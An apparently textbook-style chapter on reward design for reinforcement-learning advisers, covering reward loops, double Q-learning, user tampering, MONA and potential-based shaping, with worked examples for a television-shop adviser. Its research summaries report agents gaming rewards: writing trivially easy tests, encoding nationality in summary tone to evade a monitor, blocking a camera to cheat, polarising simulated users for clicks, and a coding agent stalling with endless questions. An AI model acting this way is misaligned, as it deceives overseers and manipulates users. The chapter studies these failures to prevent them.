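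## Training a Q-learning adviser on the reward

Once the designer has a reward, they train an agent on it. If the problem is small enough, anyone can check by hand what Q-learning will do. The example here is an invented dialogue in the television shop, where one option is pleasant but useless.

A shopper says they need a new television. The adviser can:

- chat about films, which earns 0.5 and changes nothing;
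- ask which resolution the shopper needs, which earns 0 but lets the adviser give an informed answer on the next turn, worth 1;
- recommend a set without asking, which earns 0.4.

A recommendation ends the conversation. The adviser receives a penalty c on every turn, to keep it brief. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer wants the adviser to ask and then answer.

### A narrow window for the penalty

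The three possible habits have these values:

- chat for ever: (0.5 − c)(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10(0.5 − c) = 5 − 10c
- ask, then answer: −c + 0.9(1 − c) = 0.9 − 1.9c
- answer at once: 0.4 − c

A mixed plan, such as chatting for three turns and then asking, can't beat the better of chatting forever and asking at once, because its value is a weighted average of the values of those two plans.

| Penalty c | Chat for ever | Ask, then answer | Answer at once | Best habit |
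|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Chat |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.3 | Chat |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.1 | Chat |
| 0.53 | −0.3 | −0.107 | −0.13 | Ask |
| 0.6 | −1 | −0.24 | −0.2 | Answer |

Asking beats chatting only if c is above 4.1/8.1, or about 0.51, and beats answering at once only if c is below 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A designer who raised the penalty in steps of 0.1 would miss this range. At 0.5 the adviser never stops chatting, and at 0.6 it recommends a set without finding out what the shopper needs. The second fault is harder to notice because the conversations are short, as the designer intended.

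Real shoppers eventually leave, but even if one in five left after each chat turn, chatting with no penalty would still be worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 1.8, which is twice the value of asking.

The problem is the faulty reward of 0.5 for chatting, which the penalty offsets only indirectly. If chatting earned nothing, chatting forever would be worth −10c, and asking would be best for every penalty from 0 to about 0.55, a range about eleven times as wide as with the chatting reward.

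### How the habit forms

These values are what Q-learning converges to. To see it on the way there, let c = 0.1 and the learning rate α = 0.5, and start every entry in the table at 0. After the penalty, chatting earns 0.4, asking −0.1, an uninformed answer 0.3 and an informed one 0.9. The update rule from the first section then gives:

| Step | Action | Fresh estimate | Old entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
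| 1 | Ask | −0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 | Informed answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Answer at once (new shopper) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | Ask (new shopper) | −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.305 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| 5 | Informed answer | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 6 | Chat (new shopper) | 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.535 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 7 | Chat | 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Chat | 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
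| 9 | Chat | 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Asking looks bad at step 1 because the entry for the informed answer that follows is still 0. By step 4 that entry has risen, which raises the entry for asking. Value moves back through the table this way, one step at a time. An agent that always picked the highest entry would have stopped asking after step 1, so Q-learning agents normally pick a random action some of the time.

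Chatting leads back to the same state, so its update uses the highest entry in that state, which from step 7 on is chatting's own. After step 9 that entry is 0.80. Asking can be worth at most 0.71, so from then on no number of successful questions will make it look better than chatting. Each further chat turn moves chatting's entry 5% of the remaining distance to 4, and after 50 chat turns in total it is about 3.7.

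### Reward loops in real feedback

The 0.5 reward for chatting is made up, so it proves little about real people. But there is good evidence that people do give rewards that create such loops.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone call a loop that earns more reward than it loses a *positive circuit*. If the discount factor γ is 1, repeating such a loop forever has infinite value, so the best policy never reaches the goal, however large the reward for reaching it. A lower γ makes the value finite, but it can still be large. With γ = 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth 50.

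People make positive circuits likely because they praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 people who trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill gave more positive reward than negative. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game, yet their trainers gave more praise than punishment.

The researchers then built a reward model from the feedback of each of the 19 people who had trained the car, and trained new agents on these models with different discount factors. All 19 models produced the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. The agents drove well at first, then got abruptly worse as they found the loops. With all 19 models, the agent that never reached the goal collected more predicted human reward than the agent with γ = 0.

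The trainers in this test had worked with agents that considered only the immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to agents that planned ahead. So the researchers ran a second experiment, in which 42 people trained a simulated robot to walk through a small maze, each with a fixed discount factor (γ) from 0 to 1. Training succeeded less often as the discount factor rose, and the success rate at γ = 0 differed significantly from the rates at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03). Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the models from people who had given mostly negative reward.

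These agents used value iteration and Sarsa(λ), which are relatives of Q-learning. The choice of algorithm hardly matters here, because the loop comes from the reward and the discount factor, and any algorithm that maximises the discounted sum well enough will find it. The rating task matters more, because the trainers were watching a robot and pressing two keys. Shoppers who rate a conversation may be less generous, although the mostly high ratings of chatbot answers described earlier suggest otherwise.

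### How far ahead to look

If looking ahead creates loops, a designer might set γ to 0 or close to it. Knox and Stone found that earlier projects with human trainers had all discounted future reward more steeply than is usual in reinforcement learning, and apparently nobody had noticed the pattern.

In the shop dialogue this doesn't work. With γ = 0, chatting earns 0.5, answering 0.4 and asking 0, each less the same penalty, so the adviser chats. Raising γ a little doesn't fix it either. For a general γ, asking beats chatting only if

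c > (0.5 − γ + γ²)/γ²

and beats answering at once only if

c < 1 − 0.4/γ

Both can hold only if the discount factor γ is above 5/6, or about 0.83. Below that, no penalty makes the adviser ask first. A low discount factor reduces the value of the loop, but also the value of the informed answer, which is the only reason to ask.

A short horizon suits feedback that already accounts for later consequences, as Knox and Stone believe feedback from a watching trainer does. But a shopper who rates each message with a thumb may well not reward a clarifying question. A designer who shortens the horizon therefore needs raters who reward useful questions when they are asked, and can't assume that ordinary users will.

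Another drawback of short horizons, according to *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), is that the trainer has to micromanage the agent, approving every correct step. An agent that looks ahead can learn from feedback about the goal, which still applies when the usual route is blocked, and it may find a better route than the trainer had in mind.

The researchers also found a way to keep the long horizon. In their first experiments, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could receive no more praise. They changed the setup so that reaching the goal returned the agent to the start, with future rewards still counting. In this *continuing* version of the maze, agents performed well at every discount factor below 1. According to the researchers, the agent with γ = 0.99 was the first to learn successfully from human reward with a long horizon.

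The same change helps the shop adviser. Let each recommendation lead straight to the next shopper, and let x be the reward for an informed answer. Asking and answering, shopper after shopper, is then worth

(0.9x − 1.9c)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74x − 10c

compared with 5 − 10c for endless chat. The penalty c cancels, since the adviser always pays it once a turn. Asking wins if x is above about 1.06. In the original version with no penalty, x would have had to exceed 5.6. So at x = 1 the adviser still chats, but only just, and a modest increase in the reward for a good answer is enough to change that.

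The benefit was smaller when agents updated some parts of their table more often than others. Value iteration can update every state many times between actions, while Q-learning updates only the state the agent has just left, so an agent that has explored only the chat loop has accurate values for the loop and poor ones for everything else. Knox and Stone found that agents whose updates favoured nearby states did worse even in the continuing version, apparently again because of the surplus of praise.

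### Limits on what advice can add

Another approach is to cap the feedback so that loops can't form. Papudesi and Huber (2003), in *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*, tried this long before anybody trained chatbots on ratings. Their simulated robot earned a fixed task reward for reaching a destination, and a human adviser could recommend places or moves along the way. (Here the person gave the advice and the machine received it.) The software turned each recommendation into an extra reward, but kept it below an upper limit:

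advice reward < (1 − γ) × Q-value − task reward

In the simplest case, an action leads back to the same state, and repeating it forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) times its reward. The loop is worth less than heading for the goal if that reward is less than (1 − γ) times the value of heading for the goal. In the shop dialogue with no penalty, asking is worth 0.9, so chatting could safely earn up to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It earns 0.5, more than five times the limit.

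There is also a lower limit, because criticism can cause loops too. If the adviser discourages every move out of a cycle, staying in the cycle may become the best option left. Similarly, if shoppers in the shop with no 8K sets give thumbs down to the plain "no" and to every recommendation, small talk with zero reward could become the highest-scoring choice.

When a person recommended a move and then its reverse, which would otherwise have sent the robot back and forth, the robot changed its route and still reached the destination. The test was small, and the method requires a task reward that the designer trusts, which is a demanding requirement. The limits protect that reward from the advice. An adviser trained only on ratings has no separate task reward to protect, and if the shopper's rating is also the task reward, the formula doesn't specify which part of it to cap.

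### The best of ten equally good answers

Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of its actions, even when the reward is unbiased. The update uses max Q(s′,a′), the highest estimated value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

Suppose the adviser can give any of ten answers in some state, each with a true value of 0, and its estimates of those values have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten is about 1.54 on average, and Q-learning uses the largest as the state's value. It then passes 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.39, back to the action that led to that state. If the same thing happened at every later turn, the errors would add up to nearly 14.

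More ratings reduce this error. If a single rating has a noise of 1 and each answer has 100 ratings, the noise in each average is 0.1 and the excess is about 0.15. The error is largest when the adviser has many possible answers and few ratings of each, as is normal in a conversation. It could easily determine whether the shop adviser learns to ask or to answer at once, because at c = 0.53 asking is better by only 0.023.

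The standard reply is *double Q-learning*, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010. The agent keeps two tables, A and B, and updates one of them, chosen at random, after each step. To update A, it uses A to pick the best next action and B to value it:

Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α[r + γ Q_B(s′,a*) − Q_A(s,a)]

where a* is the action with the highest entry in A for state s′. If an answer got the top entry in A through a few lucky ratings, B has learned from other conversations and has no reason to share that luck. With the ten equally good answers, the average value that B supplies is 0, which is correct.

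Double Q-learning can instead underestimate values. Suppose two answers are worth 1 and 0, with the same noise as before. A picks the worse answer about 24% of the time, so B's average value for A's pick is 0.76, although the better answer is worth 1. Designers often prefer underestimation because it makes the agent less likely to pursue an option whose high value is only an estimation error.

Double Q-learning does not correct errors that raters share. If misled shoppers overrate a false claim of 8K, that claim will score too high in both tables. The chat loop also remains. With c = 0.1, its true value under the reward the designer chose is 4, and double Q-learning will estimate that value more accurately.

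### Learning from stored conversations

Overestimation is more harmful when the agent learns from a fixed collection of old conversations. A live agent that overrates an answer will give it, receive a poor rating and correct its estimate, but an agent limited to old conversations never gets that correction. Answers that are rare in the collection also have the noisiest estimates.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues faced this problem in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), when they trained chatbots on stored conversations. They replaced the table with a neural network because the chatbot had some 20,000 possible actions at each step. Instead of double Q-learning, they used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Running the network several times with different parts switched off gives several estimates of the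 same Q-value, and a wider spread means more uncertainty. They trained on a value from the low end of that spread, so the chatbot gained little from answers whose value was very uncertain.

The researchers used implicit feedback, taken from how people behaved in the conversation and not from ratings. Because they had stored the conversations, they could define several rewards afterwards and train on each without collecting new data. Chatbots trained this way did significantly better with live users than those trained with earlier methods of learning from stored data.

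For a designer, being able to change the reward afterwards is perhaps the most useful part. A shop that has kept its transcripts can set the reward for small talk to 0 and retrain the adviser the same day. However, the transcripts give little evidence of how shoppers would respond to answers the old adviser never gave. The study also dates from an earlier generation of chatbots, much weaker than today's, so its results are not a good guide to current performance.

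### When the agent changes its users

The shopper's preferences in the dialogue stay the same however long the adviser chats. Real people change their minds, partly because of what a system shows them, and an agent that plans ahead can use that to increase its reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested this with a simulated news recommender. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 for every click. They used ordinary Q-learning with a table instead of a neural network because the table version provably converges to the best policy, so any odd behaviour would come from the reward.

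The simulation had five kinds of user, from strong left to strong right. A strong left user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Users' opinions could change in one way, loosely modelled on studies of social media. Users who saw articles from the opposing side became more likely to click on their own side's, up to a 75% chance.

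With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked more often than before. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It left centrists alone, since the simulation gave it no way to increase its reward by changing them. The same three phases appeared with users it hadn't been trained on.

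A rough calculation shows why this increased total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40% click rate get 12 clicks. Suppose that showing eight right-wing articles first (the number eight is invented) raises the click rate on left-wing articles to 75%. The eight articles get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22, all left-wing, get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. An agent with γ = 0 would never do this, because each right-wing article gets fewer immediate clicks than a left-wing one would.

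Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it chooses differently than it would have learned to if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. The definition doesn't require any intention, and designers can test for it in simulation by switching off the effect on users, training again and comparing the two policies.

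The gain from tampering was small. A crude policy that recommended at random for ten turns and then stuck with whichever source had done best earned similar rewards. Yet the recommender learned to tamper each time the researchers retrained it, because Q-learning selects only for reward and even a slight advantage is enough. Encouragingly, the small gain also means a company might lose very few clicks by ruling tampering out.

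The experiment shows that Q-learning will find such a strategy when one exists and increases the reward. It doesn't show how often one exists, because the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, which they call a great simplification. A shopping adviser's equivalent might be persuading shoppers to care about a feature of products the shop has in stock, so that later recommendations get good ratings. A later section covers evidence from language models trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

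It is difficult to prevent a recommender from changing its user's preferences to increase its reward. One proposal is to reward it according to a fixed model of what the user liked at the start, so that it gains no reward from changing the user. But people also change for their own reasons, and a user who became interested in politics would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that there is no quick fix.

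### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

A short horizon prevents loops and tampering but leaves the adviser with no reason to ask a useful question. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way round this. The agent maximises only the reward for its present step, which is the same as setting γ to 0. An overseer, either a person or another model, adds an approval score for how useful the step is likely to be later, so all the planning comes from the overseer's judgement.

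The shop dialogue is a simple test, with a product specialist as the overseer. Asking about the resolution lets the adviser replace an answer worth 0.4 with one worth 1, so the specialist gives the question 0.6. Chatting gets 0 because it doesn't lead to a better answer, and answering at once gets 0 because it ends the conversation. The totals are 0.6 for asking, 0.5 for chatting and 0.4 for answering, so the adviser asks. Each option takes one turn, so c cancels and the designer has nothing to tune. On the next turn, the informed answer earns 1, and a second question about resolution would get no approval because it would reveal nothing new.

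Both parts are necessary. If the approval stays but γ returns to 0.9 and there is no penalty, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, while chatting forever is still worth 5.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in three settings, comparing it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written.
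- A language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. With ordinary training the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor didn't catch it. With MONA it didn't.
- A simulated agent had to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that ended the episode when it saw the box go in. With ordinary training the agent learned to block the camera and push in two.

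For the last setting, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked data that the original researchers released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

The approval in that test came from a perfect overseer. Heath replaced the overseer with a model trained to predict whether a step would lead to intended behaviour or cheating, which is closer to what a company could build. The best version still never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes and mostly failed at the task. He attributes this to short training, since his runs had at most about 3,000 steps and the original ones had about a million. The agent may have avoided cheating because it did so little, so the experiment leaves open whether a learned overseer can be good enough.

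Farquhar and colleagues found that the agent can still perform well when the overseer's judgement is quite poor. When they added noise to the approval in the camera setting, the agent needed to look a few steps ahead to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon at which it performed well without cheating. Designers can therefore adjust the horizon gradually instead of choosing between one step and the whole conversation.

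### Approval and hindsight pull in different directions

The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. In the loan setting, the researchers tried an overseer that passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model, had that copy decide on the loan, and scored the step by the result. The agent went back to encoding the nationality because summaries that did so led to better results.

This seems to contradict the case for hindsight ratings. Liang and colleagues improved shopping advice by letting ratings reflect its outcome. Farquhar and colleagues say that for future systems more capable than people, they would rely on foresight and address sycophancy in other ways.

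The two results concern different faults. In the television shop, a single false sentence could mislead the shopper, who couldn't judge it at the time. MONA doesn't prevent this. If shoppers rated the small talk at 0.7 or the false claim of 8K at 1, a short-sighted adviser would still choose it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can't fix this kind of sycophancy. In the loan setting, the first step did harm only because of what it made possible in the second, and the outcome score rewarded that.

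A hindsight check is safer when the adviser can't influence the measurement of the outcome. An adviser can't change a television's resolution, so checking the resolution in hindsight is fairly safe. But if the outcome is whether the customer keeps the set, and the adviser also handles returns, training over the whole period could teach it to talk unhappy customers out of sending televisions back. It would then be better to have somebody judge each reply about returns on its merits, and to use the return rate only for testing.

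An agent trained with MONA learns only what its overseer can recognise as useful, so it won't discover good strategies that surprise everybody. MONA also removes the reward for developing bad habits that play out over many steps, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a model may have picked up such habits elsewhere in its training. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the day, where they thought monitoring and correcting faults would be enough.

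### What carries over to language models

Developers mostly train today's language models with policy-gradient methods such as PPO or preference methods such as DPO, rather than Q-learning. The proof that Q-learning converges doesn't cover either kind of method. The language models in the MONA experiments also learned by policy gradients.

Reward loops carry over to any training method whose reward covers several turns. The chat loop is worth 5 − 10c under any algorithm, although a policy-gradient method may miss it if the model rarely chats at the start of training. Cursor's Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking question after question, much as we would expect from the dialogue. If developers train on single answers with one reward each, the model has no later turns to exploit, so there are no loops between turns. Faults within one answer remain, including most sycophancy.

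The maximum in the Q-learning update has no direct counterpart in training with a reward model, but selecting answers by their scores causes the same statistical bias. If a developer generates ten equally good answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, that score will be about 1.54 too high on average when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Training towards high scores has a similar effect, because it favours answers that the reward model happens to overrate. A rough equivalent of double Q-learning is to pick the answer with one reward model and score it with another trained on different ratings. This removes the overestimate caused by chance, but not the errors that both sets of raters made.

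User tampering depends more on how far ahead the model is trained to maximize reward than on the algorithm. A model trained on one answer at a time gets no extra reward for changing what the user will want next week. That protection weakens if the company adds a reward for long conversations or returning users, because the model can then get more reward by changing the user than by answering the question.

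## Separating what users want from what they think leads to it

In the shop dialogue, chatting about films earned a reward even though it didn't help the shopper. The problem is harder when users have a good reason to value the rewarded step. A shopper gives a thumbs up to a shortlist of televisions because it should lead to a good purchase, and a patient thanks a health app for booking an appointment because it should lead to treatment. An adviser trained on these reactions earns its reward whether or not the good purchase or the treatment follows.

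*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls something people want for its own sake a *terminal goal*, and something they want for what it leads to an *instrumental goal*. In the paper's first example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. The assistant can't tell from this choice whether she likes the taste of vegetables, in which case it should cook them more often, or chose them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

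### An agent that stops halfway

To show how much harm this confusion can do, Marklund and colleagues use an agent that moves between three states:

- in the common state it earns 0 per step;
- in the halfway state, which stands for the instrumental goal, it loses 1 per step;
- in the goal state it earns a large reward M.

At each step, the agent chooses to move or stay. A move from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. A move from the halfway state always reaches the goal, and the agent always returns from the goal to the common state.

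Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves needs about 102 steps per round: 100 in the common state, one in the halfway state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that reaches the halfway state and stays there earns −1 per step, which is the worst.

Now suppose people rate the halfway state highly because the goal comes next, and the designer gives it a reward of 1 instead of −1. Staying there scores 1 per step on this proxy, while moving on scores (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21. The policy with the best proxy score therefore has the worst true result. Any reward for the halfway state above about 0.2, only a hundredth of the reward at the goal, is enough to cause this.

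The agent is this sensitive because of the long wait in the common state. If ε were 1, the agent could start the next round immediately, and staying would yield more reward only if the credit exceeded 10.

### Mixing reward with value

The halfway state has a low reward but a high *value*, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, measured against its long-run average. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy r̂ *conflates* reward and value if

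c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

where r is the true reward and V* is the value when the agent acts as well as possible. The constants c (which must be positive) and k only rescale the proxy. The number β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the *degree of conflation*. With β = 1, the proxy is pure value.

For the example, with the common state set to 0 in each column, the figures are:

| State | True reward | Value | 90% reward, 10% value |
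|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The halfway state is worth 18.6 more than the common state because an agent there has already got through a wait of about 100 steps, each worth 0.19 on average. A proxy that is only 10% value gives the halfway state almost the same credit as the designer did above. In this example, about 6% would be enough to make the agent stay.

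The paper's main theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the longer 2025 version, Marklund and colleagues prove this for M above 9/β² and ε below β/3. The threshold for M is conservative. For β = 0.1 it is 900, although M = 20 already produces the failure.

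### Which environments are at risk

According to Marklund and colleagues, two properties of the environment make it this sensitive. The environment must have high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and high-value states that it can visit often but whose own reward is well below average.

Advice can have both properties. A shopper who has bought a suitable television won't need another for years, and if the designer totals rewards separately for each conversation, nothing after the purchase counts. The adviser can also revise a shortlist as often as the shopper will put up with it, and each revision takes the shopper's time.

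Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient faces a trigger and resists the compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. A reward learned from comparing therapists' transcripts would probably credit the short abstentions because they are a sign of progress. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI therapist could get more reward by prompting one-minute abstentions indefinitely than by curing the patient.

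They also cite a real case from a 2018 experiment that trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high while the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder instead of going on. This looks like the same failure, although it involves a single agent in a video game.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the researchers leave a general version to future work. They expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for practice because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They accept that a well-meaning company would notice a therapist stuck on one-minute abstentions and fix it, but they worry that the next version would get stuck on some other step. Nobody has measured how often deployed advisers fail in this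 way, but the example shows that a small error in the reward doesn't guarantee a small loss for the user.

### Why comparisons can teach value

The designer in the example added the credit by hand, but ordinary training on comparisons can produce the same mistake. When people compare two unfinished conversations, they consider how each is likely to continue. Marklund and colleagues therefore model people as judging an unfinished sequence by the rewards so far plus the value of the state where it stops. The standard method for fitting a reward model assumes that people judge it only by the rewards so far.

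Suppose raters compare two single steps that begin in the same state. The starting state contributes equally to both, so only the values of the two end states can affect the choice. The reward model has no separate term for value, so fitting it to these choices gives the more promising end state a higher reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant.

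In the three-state example, the learned rewards would therefore be 0, 18.6 and 19.8, and the agent would stay halfway. With full conflation of this kind, any M above about 1.01 is enough when ε = 0.01.

An earlier section showed how an adviser can raise its ratings by distorting what users expect. In this proof, the raters forecast perfectly and the agent still learns the wrong reward, so better-informed raters wouldn't solve the problem. Showing raters complete cases would help, because nothing remains to forecast once they have seen the final outcome. With longer but still unfinished sequences, the standard method learns a mixture of reward and value.

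### Potential-based shaping

Designers often reward intermediate steps, a practice called *reward shaping*, because an agent rewarded only at the end may take a very long time to learn. Marklund and colleagues recall a simulated cyclist from 1998 that earned a reward for moving closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination at varying distances, collecting the reward on each approach without ever arriving.

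Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without this risk. The designer gives every state s a *potential* Φ(s), a guess at how promising it is, and adds to the reward for each step from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent earns credit when it reaches a more promising state and pays it back when it leaves for a worse one. The cyclist would lose as much by riding away as it gained by approaching, apart from the small effect of discounting.

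This leaves the best policy unchanged because the added terms cancel along any sequence of steps. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, which removes the γΦ(s₁). After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The second term depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy. The first term is zero if the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only condition on the potential in tasks that end. Every policy's total then changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same even if the potentials are bad guesses.

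In the shortlist example, suppose γ = 0.9. Making or revising a shortlist has a reward of 0, and a recommendation based on one has a reward of 1 and ends the conversation. If the designer adds a plain bonus of 0.6 each time the adviser makes or revises a shortlist, revising forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Making one shortlist and then recommending is worth only 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, so the adviser never recommends anything.

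Now replace the bonus with a potential of 0.6 for having a shortlist and 0 for the start and the end:

- making the shortlist earns 0.9 × 0.6 − 0 = 0.54;
- revising it earns 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.06;
- recommending a set earns 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

One shortlist followed by a recommendation is worth 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.9, the same as with no shaping. Revising the shortlist forever is worth 0.54 − 0.54 = 0. The adviser still gets an early signal that a shortlist is useful, but it can't accumulate reward from shortlists alone.

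Giving the bonus only once would also stop the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which course of action scores best. Suppose a shopper already knows which set they want, and a direct answer would score 1. Making a shortlist first would score 1.5 with a one-time bonus, so the adviser would make a shortlist nobody needs. With the potential, the direct answer still scores 1 and making the shortlist first scores 0.9. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, only additions of this form leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. Without knowing more about the task, a designer can't rule out that any other addition will change it.

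### What shaping leaves to the designer

A designer might naturally use the shopper's confidence as the potential, since confidence often rises as a conversation goes well. But if the designer forgets to set this potential to zero in the final state, the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) is a bonus for leaving the shopper confident, and the adviser can earn it with a false claim.

Shaping also preserves the best policy for whatever reward the designer started with. If that reward is a star rating at the end of the chat, the shaped adviser will still do best by getting a high rating. When an adviser trains on single answers, the formula has no effect, because every answer ends the episode and so receives the same −Φ(s).

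*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to supply the potentials. It notes that other methods use a language model's scores directly as rewards, which can change the best policy when those scores are wrong. A poor potential can still slow training, and an adviser whose training stops early may not have found the best policy.

Recent papers seem to disagree about potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof that the guarantee still holds, while *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly. The difference comes from the cancellation, which requires the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state to match the amount added when it arrived. A designer who updates the potentials in between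 therefore has to subtract the old value.

### Reading a preference as an advantage

Another reply is that people's preferences may already be in a safe form. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that people often judge how good a decision was compared with the best one available. This is the *advantage* from the discussion of COACH, but measured against the best behaviour instead of the agent's usual behaviour.

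The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. In the shortlist example without bonuses, the state in which the shopper has a shortlist is worth 1, because the adviser can recommend a set immediately. Revising the list first is worth 0.9, so its advantage is −0.1. A shopper who judges decisions would approve of the first shortlist and object to an unnecessary second one, but a reward model that scores only the resulting state would give both the same high reward.

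If a reward model learned these advantages exactly, the designer could use them as rewards without changing the best policy. No loop could earn more than 0, and only the best actions would avoid a loss. Knox and colleagues show that using the advantages this way is the same as shaping the true reward with Φ = V*. This result may help explain why standard training works as well as it does despite its doubtful assumption about how people choose.

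In practice, the learned scores contain errors. One serious error is that training may shift every score by the same amount, because comparisons don't fix the zero point. Suppose training adds 0.2 to every advantage in the example. An immediate recommendation now earns 0.2 and ends the conversation, while each revision earns 0.1, or 1.0 in total if the adviser never stops. A shift in the other direction can make the adviser end conversations too soon.

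Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared agents that treated the learned scores as rewards to add up with agents that chose the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. The researchers' explanation was that an agent that adds up scores keeps going if some loop has a positive total and stops if every loop has a negative one, and 73 of the 75 runs fitted it. Showing the reward model what happens after a task ends, with a reward of 0, moved the best scores closer to 0 but not all the way.

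Choosing the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, because adding a constant doesn't change which action scores highest. Knox and colleagues point out that chatbot training already does something similar when it treats each answer as a complete task and ignores later turns. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but it makes sense if they are advantages, since the rater has already taken those turns into account.

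### When the rater is wrong about the world

The advantage reading assumes that raters know what different actions lead to. But a shopper might prefer conversations that end with an extended warranty because they mistakenly believe it prevents faults. Software that interprets the ratings as if the shopper knew that warranties don't prevent faults would infer that the shopper wants warranties for their own sake.

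In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose fitting two functions to people's choices at once. One is the reward for each step, and the other is the person's own, possibly mistaken, estimate of what will follow from the final state. The shopper's faith in warranties would go into the second function, and the designer would train the adviser only on the first.

They tried this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side. Their choices differed, but the method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons for a grid of 25 squares, even though the simulated people chose exactly as the model assumed. This suggests that separating goals from beliefs in open-ended conversations would take far more data.

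Learning was faster when both sequences in a comparison ended in the same state, because the forecasts then cancel. A shop could ask raters to compare two conversations in which the customer bought the same television at the same price. Any preference would then be about the conversations themselves, such as how long they took. These comparisons can't measure how much a suitable television is worth, so the shop would still need ratings of outcomes.

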